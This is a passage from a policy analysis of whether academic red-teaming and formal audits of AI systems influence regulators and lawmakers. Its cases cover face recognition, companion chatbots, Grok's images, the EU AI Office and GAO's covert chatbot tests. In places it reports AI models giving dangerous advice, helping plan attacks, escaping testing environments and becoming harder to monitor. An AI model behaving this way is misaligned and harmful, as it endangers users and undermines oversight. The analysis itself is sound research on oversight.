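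In the 2025 edition, the average fell to about 40. Some of that fall occurred because the researchers had revised the indicators, in part to require more, and had added companies that disclose little, such as xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each. But Meta had been in every edition, and its score dropped from 60 to 31. IBM scored 95 under the same rules, so a high score was still possible.

Disclosure is easy to reverse because a company has to do it again for every new model. A company that documented its training data in 2024 can leave the next set undocumented. Companies also have to carry many safety fixes, such as a filter, a standing instruction or a warning to parents, over to each new version of a product. IBM's and Microsoft's improvements in 2018 probably lasted longer because they came from better training data, which the companies could use again. If a chatbot's only fix was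 a filter, a single retest a month after publication would be too early to show whether a later version dropped it. The research team would do better to save part of its budget for another retest after the next major release.

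## Do published findings change what regulators and lawmakers do?

Researchers who want lasting change have a reason to aim their findings at regulators and lawmakers as well as developers, because a company can drop a safety fix when it releases its next model more easily than it can drop a legal duty. However, a paper can make some progress through any of the usual policy channels without changing a decision.

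| Route | What happens | Why it may prove little |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | An agency or legislature refers to the study in an official document | Staff may add the reference after the decision |
| Testimony | A committee questions the researchers | Politicians choose the witnesses, often people who agree with them |
| Formal complaint | Researchers or campaigners ask a regulator to act against a company | The regulator may do nothing |
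| Investigation | A regulator demands answers from a company | A news story or a lawsuit may have started it |
| Standard | A technical body adopts the researchers' measurement, or one like it | Companies may be free to ignore it |
| Statute | A legislature passes a law | Many people shape a law, and few laws name their sources |

The weakest kind of citation is a document that a politician adds to a hearing record. At one U.S. House of Representatives hearing, Representative Perry submitted an Apollo Research report on deceptive behaviour in AI models, which the organisation tests for. The record also includes an attendance sheet and an article about Arizona's technology industry. Somebody in Perry's office evidently knew about the report, but its inclusion in the record doesn't mean any other member read it.

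A claim that a study influenced a decision is stronger if the official text cites the study. A missing citation is only weak evidence against influence, since statutes rarely have footnotes. A rule that includes something peculiar to one study was probably influenced by it. Dates matter too, because a study can't have caused a decision that came before it. The claim is weaker if other pressures, such as a death, a lawsuit or an election, would have been enough to produce the same decision.

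Each case below gets one of four grades for the evidence that research influenced the decision. "Strong" means officials cited the study, the dates fit, and other pressures don't easily explain the decision. "Moderate" means the dates fit and officials cited the research or plainly relied on its findings, but they might have acted anyway. "Weak" means there is little evidence besides the dates. If the decision came first, the grade is "none".

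### Face recognition

Congress was interested in face recognition before the best-known university audits were published. In March 2017 the House oversight committee held a hearing on the FBI's use of the technology, and members heard that it misidentified black people more often than white people. *Gender Shades*, which found large racial gaps in the accuracy of software that guesses a person's gender, came out eleven months later, and a follow-up came out in January 2019. That May the same committee called Joy Buolamwini, who had worked on both audits, to testify alongside lawyers from Georgetown University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Members of both parties said they wanted limits on the technology. The committee held two more hearings by January 2020, but no bill from that period to restrict police use nationwide became law.

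The audits had a clearer effect on measurement. In December 2019 NIST, the US standards institute, published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms from 99 developers. It used about 18 million photographs to see how errors varied with sex, age, and race or country of birth. In the report's introduction, NIST traces public claims of bias to the two audits and to an earlier Georgetown report on police use of face recognition.

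NIST also corrected people who had read too much into the audits. It pointed out that Buolamwini and colleagues had studied software that guesses someone's gender, not software that recognises who the person is. Amazon had made a similar complaint earlier that year. When NIST tested recognition itself, many algorithms did produce far more false matches for African American and Asian faces, although the gap varied greatly between algorithms and was very small for some of the most accurate. An outside study can hardly hope for a better result, since a public body with much more data took up the concern, confirmed part of it, and explained the limits of the original evidence.

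The companies restricted their own products in June 2020. IBM told Congress that it no longer sold general-purpose face-recognition software, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to US police until a federal law governed the technology. All three acted within four days, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd and protests spread across the country. The companies had taken no such step during nearly a year and a half of criticism after the second audit, so the protests must explain the timing. The audits may help explain why the companies restricted face recognition rather than other technology sold to police, since researchers had already tied it to racial bias.

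Boston's council banned city departments from using face surveillance the same month. The sponsors argued, among other things, that the technology was racially biased. On the day of the vote, The New York Times reported that Detroit police had arrested an innocent black man, Robert Williams, after a false match. Boston's police also said they weren't using the technology, which made it easier to ban.

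| Outcome | Did officials use the audits? | Other pressure | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| House hearing, May 2019 | Yes, as testimony | The 2017 hearing and civil-liberties campaigns | Moderate |
| NIST's tests, December 2019 | Yes, in the introduction | The Georgetown report | Strong |
| Company restrictions, June 2020 | Not by name | Nationwide protests | Weak |
| Boston's ban, June 2020 | The sponsors relied on the finding of bias | Protests, a wrongful arrest, fear of surveillance | Moderate |

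NIST's response is the least dramatic outcome and has the strongest grade. NIST's job is to measure things, so a new measurement gave it an obvious next task. A legislature also has to consider the police, the companies and the voters, so a study is a small part of its decision.

### Companion chatbots and children

Companion chatbots play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. In April 2025 the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media published risk assessments of three of them, Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, produced with clinicians and researchers at Stanford University. Testers posing as teenagers got the chatbots to have sexual conversations and give dangerous advice. Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use companion chatbots.

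In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, and take measures to avoid showing the user sexual images.

State Senator Steve Padilla introduced the law as a bill in January 2025, three months before Common Sense published its assessments, so the assessments did not prompt it. Padilla was responding to the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October and later campaigned for the bill.

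SB 243 doesn't follow Common Sense's main recommendation either, because it lets children use companion chatbots. A stricter California bill sponsored by Common Sense, AB 1064, would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, saying it might amount to a ban on minors' use. The assessments therefore get "none" for starting SB 243 and "weak" for influencing its final form. They may have strengthened the case for passing some law, but SB 243 lacks the restriction they most directly supported.

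#### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, ordered seven companies on 11 September 2025 to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders sought information for a study and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. They went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The timing is consistent with the April assessments having prompted the orders, but the list of companies fits that explanation less well. It includes the maker of Character.AI but not the makers of Nomi and Replika, the other two products assessed in April.

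Common Sense had also criticised Meta AI and Google's Gemini, but only in the two weeks before the orders, when the FTC was presumably already drafting them. Other events in August also gave the FTC reason to act. Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions warned AI companies that they would answer for harm to children. In June, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America had filed a complaint with the FTC about chatbots that posed as therapists. The assessments get a "weak" grade here because the FTC would very probably have sent its orders without them.

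Five days after the FTC's orders, a Common Sense staff member testified at a Senate hearing on harm from chatbots, as did Garcia and Raine's father. This deserves a "moderate" grade because senators heard the research directly, although the parents were the reason for the hearing. The bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced two weeks later resembled the lawsuits more than the tests. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, explains that it would treat AI systems as products and let parents sue if one harmed their child. A bill modelled on the assessments would more likely have restricted sales to minors or required testing.

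The tests still added evidence that a lawsuit doesn't provide. A lawsuit concerns one child, and the company can dispute why that child died. Testers can't show that a chatbot caused a death, but they can show that several products behave dangerously towards new accounts. A senator who hears both kinds of evidence has less reason to regard the death as a freak event, though the public record doesn't show how much difference the tests made.

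### Sexualised images from Grok

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real people to make them appear nearly undressed. Outside researchers began measuring the problem almost immediately. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly (2026), 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

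The larger estimates came later. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate for a figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) cites about 3 million in less than two weeks, including thousands that appeared to show minors. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because the lower one is a minimum and covers only images of women over a shorter period.

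Two regulators were already moving by then.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its internal documents about Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 15 January | X says it has stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people |
| 22 January | The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate publish their estimates |
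| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 27 July | An EU ban on AI systems that make such images becomes law |
| 2 December | The ban begins to apply |

The big estimates came too late to explain Ofcom's investigation. The AI Forensics study was early enough, but Ofcom (2026) didn't name it when announcing the investigation. Ofcom called the reports of undressed images "deeply concerning" (Law Society of Ireland, *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe*, 2026), and its follow-up statement (Ofcom, 2026) also mentioned "concerning reports" without crediting a measurement. Ofcom's staff may well have read the study, but they could also see the images for themselves, because X was full of them. The evidence that published findings prompted the investigation is therefore graded "weak".

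A British minister cited a published finding on the day Ofcom opened its investigation. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told the House of Commons that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that traces child abuse images, had reported criminal imagery of children as young as 11. The claim was only that such imagery existed, with no count. Kendall also announced that an offence of creating intimate images without consent would come into force that week. Parliament had passed the offence in 2025, so neither the charity nor Grok led to the law, but together they probably made it take effect sooner. The charity's finding is therefore graded "moderate" for its effect on the timing and "none" for its effect on the law itself.

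Estimates of scale were more useful to the European Commission than to Britain, whose new offence can apply to a single image. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and scale is part of what makes a risk systemic. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) identifies Articles 34 and 35 as the basis for the case. The evidence that the estimates started the investigation is also weak. They came out four days before the Commission acted, but its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), cited neither, and the order to keep documents shows that officials were preparing a case two weeks before either appeared. The estimates could still matter to the outcome if the Commission has to show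 how many people X exposed to the images.

#### The ban

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, about six weeks before Grok's images appeared. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* describes the package's purpose as simplifying the EU's AI Act and reducing costs for business. By the time the European Parliament and the member states adopted it in June 2026, it included a ban on AI practices that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Mondaq's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) lists the ban alongside a delay to the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

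The timing makes it very likely that the ban was connected to Grok, but it doesn't show whether the measurements mattered or whether the images alone would have been enough. Other governments were also moving toward bans, and Britain had announced plans to outlaw "nudification" apps in December, shortly before the Grok episode. The measurements are graded "weak" as a cause of the ban, and the Grok episode "strong".

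Counts of images showing "minimal attire" don't measure how many images broke the law. Some people post swimsuit pictures of themselves and are happy for Grok to edit them, and researchers can't tell from a picture who consented. Lawmakers could ban the practice without knowing how many images were illegal, but a court setting a fine might care a great deal about the number.

Regulators may also lack the legal power to act on a finding. In February, Ofcom explained that Britain's Online Safety Act only partly covers AI chatbots. Ofcom could investigate how X handled images that users shared there, but not the creation of images in the separate Grok app. Even a flawless test of that app might give Ofcom nothing it could act on. Researchers who hope for an investigation should therefore check what the regulator's powers cover before choosing which version of a product to test.

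### A direct line to the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act set up a scientific panel of independent experts that can formally warn regulators. The panel does this by sending a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 90 of the Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter category of models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities this category requires if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

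The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Members prepare an alert, which they can do on their own initiative.
2. A simple majority of the panel votes for it. With 60 members, that means 31.
3. The panel sends the alert through a secure system, with its reasons and the relevant facts.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to process it, but the period starts only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information.
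5. The office either takes action or closes the alert.

If the AI Office acts on an alert, it can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model itself and request changes. An alert can also lead the Commission to put the model in the systemic-risk category, which brings extra duties (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The panel can't force any of this, because the AI Office has to consider an alert but doesn't have to agree with it.

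A university team outside the panel can't send an alert. It would have to persuade a member to draft one and 30 others to vote for it. Personal contacts should help, since most of the members work in academia and some test AI systems themselves. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Daniel Paleka, who helped show that customers could copy part of OpenAI's models, and Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the criticism of how companies handle jailbreak reports. The panel's chair can also request a hearing with outsiders if at least three members want one, and the conclusions have to be public.

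#### Why an ordinary complaint may not work

The AI Office also has an online complaint form, but Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the form excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers. Companies that build products on such a model can make those complaints through a separate channel. A third channel takes anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a developer. None of these channels is well suited to a university team that has found a flaw in a model by using it as a customer, which makes the panel more important.

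Not every finding would suit the panel. In the invented example, the medicines chatbot's missing referral could do serious harm, but it is a fault in one company's product and hardly a risk at EU level. The jailbreak that made three companies' chatbots explain how to poison someone is more likely to be suitable, particularly if the team could trace it to the underlying models.

#### Has anyone used it?

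The AI Act's scientific panel has apparently not sent the European Commission any alerts. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until August 2026, when it would gain its full investigative powers. But it appointed the panel's members only on 1 June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert for ten of those twelve months. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (European Commission) describes the panel's work up to 23 November and mentions no alert. The panel may still have sent one confidentially, because the rules on what it must publish don't mention alerts by name.

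Panel members have had some influence by a less formal route. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped from testing environments, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from both companies. Officials asked about every case of a model breaking containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

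The AI Office had sent its first formal requests on 29 August, less than a month after its powers took effect. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one group of questions covered safety, security and independent external evaluations. A new regulator could reasonably have asked about these subjects regardless of what researchers had published. The later questions followed incidents at the companies, not papers by outsiders. The panel has given scientists a say in what the regulator asks, but has yet to show that an outside finding can start a case.

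### After the GAO report

In covert tests, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) got four popular chatbots to help plan attacks. It finished its report on 16 October 2026 and released it on 18 November, according to MeriTalk (2026), about two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress. The report contains no recommendations because it reviews private products rather than a government agency, Kevin Walsh said in a GAO video cited by FedScoop.

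GAO usually follows up a covert test by briefing the agency that failed it and, if necessary, suggesting remedies. GAO's *Investigative Operations* describes one such test, in which investigators used counterfeit documents to carry radioactive material across both US land borders. GAO can't follow up with Anthropic or OpenAI in this way, so the next step fell to Congress.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the tests, takes over the Senate's homeland security committee in January and has promised that one of its first hearings will be on AI safety. In NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026), she proposed that companies not release a new model until it is clear that its safeguards would prevent the kind of misuse GAO found. She also wants companies to tell the police about people who attempt such misuse, and wants Congress to consider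 whether the country needs defensive AI of its own. Democrats plan to combine this with other committees' work in a single package, which would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Hassan cites the report repeatedly, so it easily passes the first test, but the dates are weaker evidence of its influence. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal had proposed compulsory pre-release checks more than a year earlier, in September 2025. Their bill, described in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, would keep an advanced system off the market until its developer had complied with a federal testing programme, and would fine developers that ignored the programme $1 million a day.

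In November 2025 the House passed a bill by the Republican August Pfluger that would require yearly assessments of how terrorists use generative AI. In March 2026 Pfluger asked GAO for his own review of threats from AI-enabled terrorism (House Homeland Security Committee, *Subcommittee Chairman Pfluger Requests GAO Review of Threats Posed by AI-Enabled Terrorism*, 2026). A news report on the committee's website describes an April demonstration that showed lawmakers how chatbots could help somebody plan a bombing or a mass shooting. That week, Florida's attorney general widened an investigation of OpenAI because the suspect in a shooting at Florida State University had allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT. In June dozens of House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind about chatbots and violence, according to Kingdollar's *NC members of Congress call on Google, OpenAI to address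 chatbot involvement* (2026).

The GAO report's influence on the January hearing therefore rates as "moderate". Hassan would probably have held a hearing on AI anyway, but perhaps not so soon or on this subject. The report's influence on the idea of checks before release rates as "none", since other senators had already written that idea into a bill. No law has changed yet.

The proposal also requires more than testing can show, because a developer can't prove that its safeguards will hold against every determined attacker. A workable law would have to state which tests a model must pass and how many failures Congress will tolerate. The hearings would be a good place to discuss that number, although few politicians would want to propose one.

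### Do vivid findings set the wrong priorities?

A chatbot that recommends a time and place for a bombing is more newsworthy than one that omits a pregnancy warning when describing a medicine. The omission might hurt more people, since customers ask about medicines every day and very few people plan bombings. If lawmakers respond mainly to shocking findings, researchers will look for them, and dull but common harms will go unstudied and unregulated.

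The GAO report partly supports this objection. According to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), GAO thought the chatbots could suggest ideas that basic research wouldn't readily find, but it admitted that the details weren't new and that the time needed would vary with the user's experience. Press releases tend to drop caveats like these, and Hassan said simply that a terrorist could "walk away with a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours.

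Some scientists worry about the same tendency in warnings about AI in general. *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that members of a United Nations panel criticised former AI company employees' predictions of human extinction. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and takes such risks seriously, said the trouble with shouting loudly is that "someone else can also shout very loudly". He wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can plausibly extrapolate. Red-teamers can do this more easily than forecasters because they have a record of what the product did.

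One reply is that some findings are shocking because the harm is severe. Grok's images humiliated very large numbers of real people, and a regulator that had waited for a less shocking subject would have made a mistake. Another is that a vivid finding can lead to duller but more detailed work. *Gender Shades* drew attention with a few striking error rates, and NIST followed it with tables on 189 algorithms. Hardly anybody outside the field has read those tables, but they are more useful to a police force choosing a product.

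Both replies are right about investigations, which are meant to find out whether a striking result is typical, but they apply less well to statutes. How much evidence a law needs should depend on how much harm the law would do if the finding turned out to be unrepresentative. The EU's ban on making sexual images without consent places almost no burden on honest users, so lawmakers didn't need a precise failure rate. A rule that lets a government hold back every new model could delay useful products for hundreds of millions of people. Four test runs are enough to justify a hearing on such a rule, but not enough to decide whether to adopt it.

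### Evidence for a decision already made

The other objection is that politicians decide first and look for a study afterwards. In 1979, Carol Weiss, who studied how governments use research, called this a "political" use of research. People whose interests or ideology have fixed their position use whatever evidence supports it. The dates in these cases often fit her description. Padilla's bill came before the Common Sense assessments, and the proposal for checks before release came before GAO's tests. Hassan called for regulation after receiving evidence about the misuse of AI, but she had asked for that evidence, so her response was to be expected.

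Weiss still thought research had some use. Evidence to cite in a debate matters, particularly if some of the people voting are undecided. Even a study that changes nobody's mind may give a bill's supporters the confidence to spend time on it rather than on other bills. Hassan also took some risk, because GAO was free to report that all four chatbots had held firm, and the companies would have quoted that result for years.

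Weiss also described a slower process, which she called enlightenment, in which research gradually changes what people regard as a problem. Few city councillors would have asked before 2018 whether a camera system worked equally well on everyone, but by 2020 it was an obvious question. No official document records when that changed, so the three tests will miss this kind of influence, and the grades here are probably too low for *Gender Shades* in particular. The tests do protect against overstating influence, which is the more common error among people who write about their own research.

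Comparing drafts of a bill can sometimes show whether a study influenced it. If lawmakers amend a bill after a paper comes out, and the amendment addresses something only that paper had shown, then they were still deciding when they read it. The bill that follows the January hearings will allow such a comparison. A requirement to test whole conversations, and not only single replies, would suggest that someone learned from GAO's report. If the bill only repeats what Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2025, the report will have supplied little more than an argument for it.

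## Can formal audits replace open academic testing?

Illinois now requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and Congress is considering a similar rule. Even if auditors can read a company's records and question its staff, university teams still have reason to test chatbots. The main reason is that the new laws direct auditors towards catastrophes, while academic red-teamers mostly find much less severe harms.

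### What the laws require

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The following details come from the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, the audits apply to any developer that has used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and take no copies.

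The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules on safety and disclosure. The most important rule requires the developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as how the developer protects unreleased models from theft, but the developer decides most of what it promises about them. A developer with modest promises could therefore pass more easily than one with ambitious promises that it sometimes breaks. The auditor must also assess the developer's "internal controls", which the Act doesn't define (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer then chooses what to redact from the audit report and publishes the redacted copy with a summary. The state's attorney general and emergency agency also receive the redacted copy.

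California made its system voluntary. SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations". The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework, and the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) says that no developer has to hire one of these organisations. A developer might still choose to hire one, because a court can take the audit into account if somebody sues the developer over harm done by its AI. Universities can apply to become auditors.

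A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 if they work on behalf of somebody else to check the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give its report to the audited company. Neither law requires anyone to publish the findings.

The registration rule shouldn't affect a team like the pharmacist's, which works for itself and tests replies rather than internal controls. It is less clear whether the rule covers commissioned studies. For example, a children's charity might pay a university to check whether a companion chatbot has the procedure for suicidal users that California's SB 243 requires. The university would be assessing a legally required safeguard for a third party, so it could arguably need to register.

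The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It was still in committee in September (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a yearly audit much like Illinois's. The very largest developers would also need a verification organisation that is licensed by the Commerce Department and reports at least every six months.

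| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is audited | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ calculations and revenue over $500 million a year | Nobody has to be | Developers with such a model and, over three years, revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | The same, with revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
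| By whom | A competent third party that the developer hires | A registered auditor, which the state may also have designated | A competent third party that the developer hires | A licensed organisation that the developer hires |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Whatever the company agrees to | Materials, staff and systems | The same, and the verifier must report any important limits |
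| Criteria | The Act's rules, including the developer's own framework | State law and recognised industry standards | The developer's own framework | Whether the developer's precautions are adequate |
| What is published | A summary and a redacted report | No findings have to be | A summary and a redacted report | The same, and federal officials can see the full version |

The licensed verifier would have the hardest job, judging whether the framework is good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No laboratory test can quantify either, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

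The bill would also let officials raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could go unaudited. Another bill, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, would set up a framework for testing frontier models before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### The audits that reformers want

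Brundage and colleagues proposed a much broader kind of audit in January 2026. It would cover deliberate misuse, theft of models and data, errors that harm users, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The auditors would choose their own measurements instead of checking only those the company prefers.

Their proposal grades audits by four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice. Level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, gives the auditor more confidential information, so it relies less on what the company says. An auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about something important only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. For the next few years, a clean audit will mean roughly that the auditor found nothing wrong in what the company let it see.

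To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial relationships and use standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They want a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a new body to supervise the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges.

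California has adopted some of this. AB 1405 bars people from an audit if they had an important role at the company in the subject of the audit during the previous 12 months. But the law's specific ban on auditors taking a job with the company applies only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterwards has a reason to write a lenient report. An earlier draft, also in CalMatters, would have made auditors wait 12 months after the audit.

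*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, offers guidance on carrying out SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The report concludes that California needs more people and organisations able to do this checking.

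Its contributors illustrate the difficulty. By the time it appeared, one writer had joined Anthropic, another had joined California's emergency services office, and an adviser had gone to OpenAI. Ziosi and colleagues disclose these moves, which don't make their advice wrong. But auditors will have to come from the same small group of experts, and strict waiting periods will shrink that group further.

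The "trust but verify" approach comes from an earlier report to the state, which also recommended safe harbors for outside evaluators, like those for people who test computer security (Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025)). Brundage and colleagues want targeted safe harbors for both researchers and auditors, and would require auditors to follow established good practice to qualify. Neither of California's September laws includes a safe harbor. The FRONTIER Act would make licensed verifiers immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, but that immunity would not help a university team that loses its account.

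In the November 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would put evaluators inside the laboratories, alongside compulsory risk assessments and outside testing. An evaluator who was there every week could look at a new model while engineers were still working on it, whereas a yearly auditor might arrive months too late. But people who work beside the engineers every day may come to see problems as the engineers do. Much would depend on who paid the evaluators and whether they could publish over the company's objections.

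### A flaw that only an auditor could find

No university could have warned anyone about the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Tech Policy Press reports that the OpenAI agent involved was running on two models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, and that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. Outsiders couldn't test the prototype because it wasn't on sale, and only OpenAI could see how it had set up the test.

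An auditor could have looked. Suppose a developer's framework promises that it tests hacking ability only on computers with no route to the internet. The auditor asks for a list of last quarter's tests, finds 40, picks ten at random and checks the network settings. If 12 of the 40 tests had a route to the internet, the sample has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. If only two did, the sample will miss both 56% of the time:

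(30 × 29) / (40 × 39) ≈ 0.56

One dangerous test can be enough for a breach, so the auditor should have software check all 40 tests. Even that works only if the list is complete, because a company that left off the worst test could still pass, and an auditor at level 1 or 2 might never know.

### A flaw that an auditor would miss

The medicines chatbot from the invented example omits the pregnancy referral in 29% of its Tagalog replies. Its maker probably pays to use another company's model and would be far too small for the Illinois law to require an audit. But suppose the maker were as big as OpenAI.

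Illinois's framework rules concern "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model also has to contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping control. Bad advice about medicines isn't on the list, and it would harm one patient at a time, so hundreds of injuries wouldn't add up to a single incident. The auditor could truthfully report that the company had complied with all the rules even if its model gave such advice.

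The same would be true of ChatGPT Health's advice on worsening asthma and the unsafe advice that chatbots gave abuse survivors. Even the attack plans in GAO's covert tests might not count, because the Act excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, and GAO said the information it obtained wasn't new.

An audit designed by Brundage and colleagues would do better because it would cover errors that harm users. But somebody would still have to think of asking about pregnancy in Tagalog. Auditors work from criteria, which can include only harms that the people writing them have already thought of. The pharmacist and the linguist didn't need anyone to list the problem first, because they started from what they knew about patients and languages. This is the best argument for open testing, and it would still hold under better audit laws.

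### The auditors' case and the academics' case

| | Formal audit | Open academic testing |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Records, staff and unreleased models | Usually what any customer gets |
| Independence | No financial stake in the company, which nevertheless usually chooses and pays the auditor | No client, though grants or free credits can create a conflict |
| Range of harms | Mainly catastrophic risks under the new laws | Anything that researchers think of testing |
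| Speed | Usually every six or 12 months | From a few weeks to a year or more |
| Cost | Probably high, and the developer pays | Low for most chatbots, much higher for agents |
| Publicity | A summary and a redacted report, or nothing | A full paper, sometimes without dangerous details |

Supporters of audits can point out that a company may show an auditor how it trains a model, or how it decided to release one, because the auditor has promised to keep the details private. It won't show them to a team that intends to publish whatever it finds. Brundage and colleagues add that readers can seldom tell from public information exactly how a company ran its tests, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

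Academic teams choose their own questions, graders and number of tries, so their failure rates often aren't comparable. Auditors who follow one procedure could compare companies fairly and track changes from year to year.

The academics' strongest reply is that auditors depend on developers for business. Illinois prevents a developer from paying more for a good result, but an auditor may still want the contract again next year. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. A university team has no client to lose, but it may want a dramatic result. Because these biases run in opposite directions, having both kinds of tester is safer than having either alone.

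Openness also lets others correct mistakes. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could re-examine the ChatGPT Health study because its cases were public. Nobody can do this for an Illinois audit if the company has blacked out the important pages. The FRONTIER Act would reduce the problem for the largest developers it covers by letting officials challenge excessive redactions and order a new assessment to check the findings, but other researchers still couldn't repeat the work.

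A clean audit may also mislead customers. A company could advertise that independent experts had audited it, and a pregnant customer might reasonably assume the experts had checked its medical advice. The published summary should prominently state what the auditor didn't examine. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe the limitations of their work, but only in the report they give the company.

### Can universities keep up?

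Products change quickly, and the evidence on whether academics can keep up is mixed. The ChatGPT Health study came out within seven weeks of the product's launch, but by the time the NYU study appeared, newer models had already replaced the general models it tested. Coordinated disclosure adds to the delay. If a team tests for a month, gives the company 90 days and takes another month to publish, the process lasts five months, and customers may have a different model by then.

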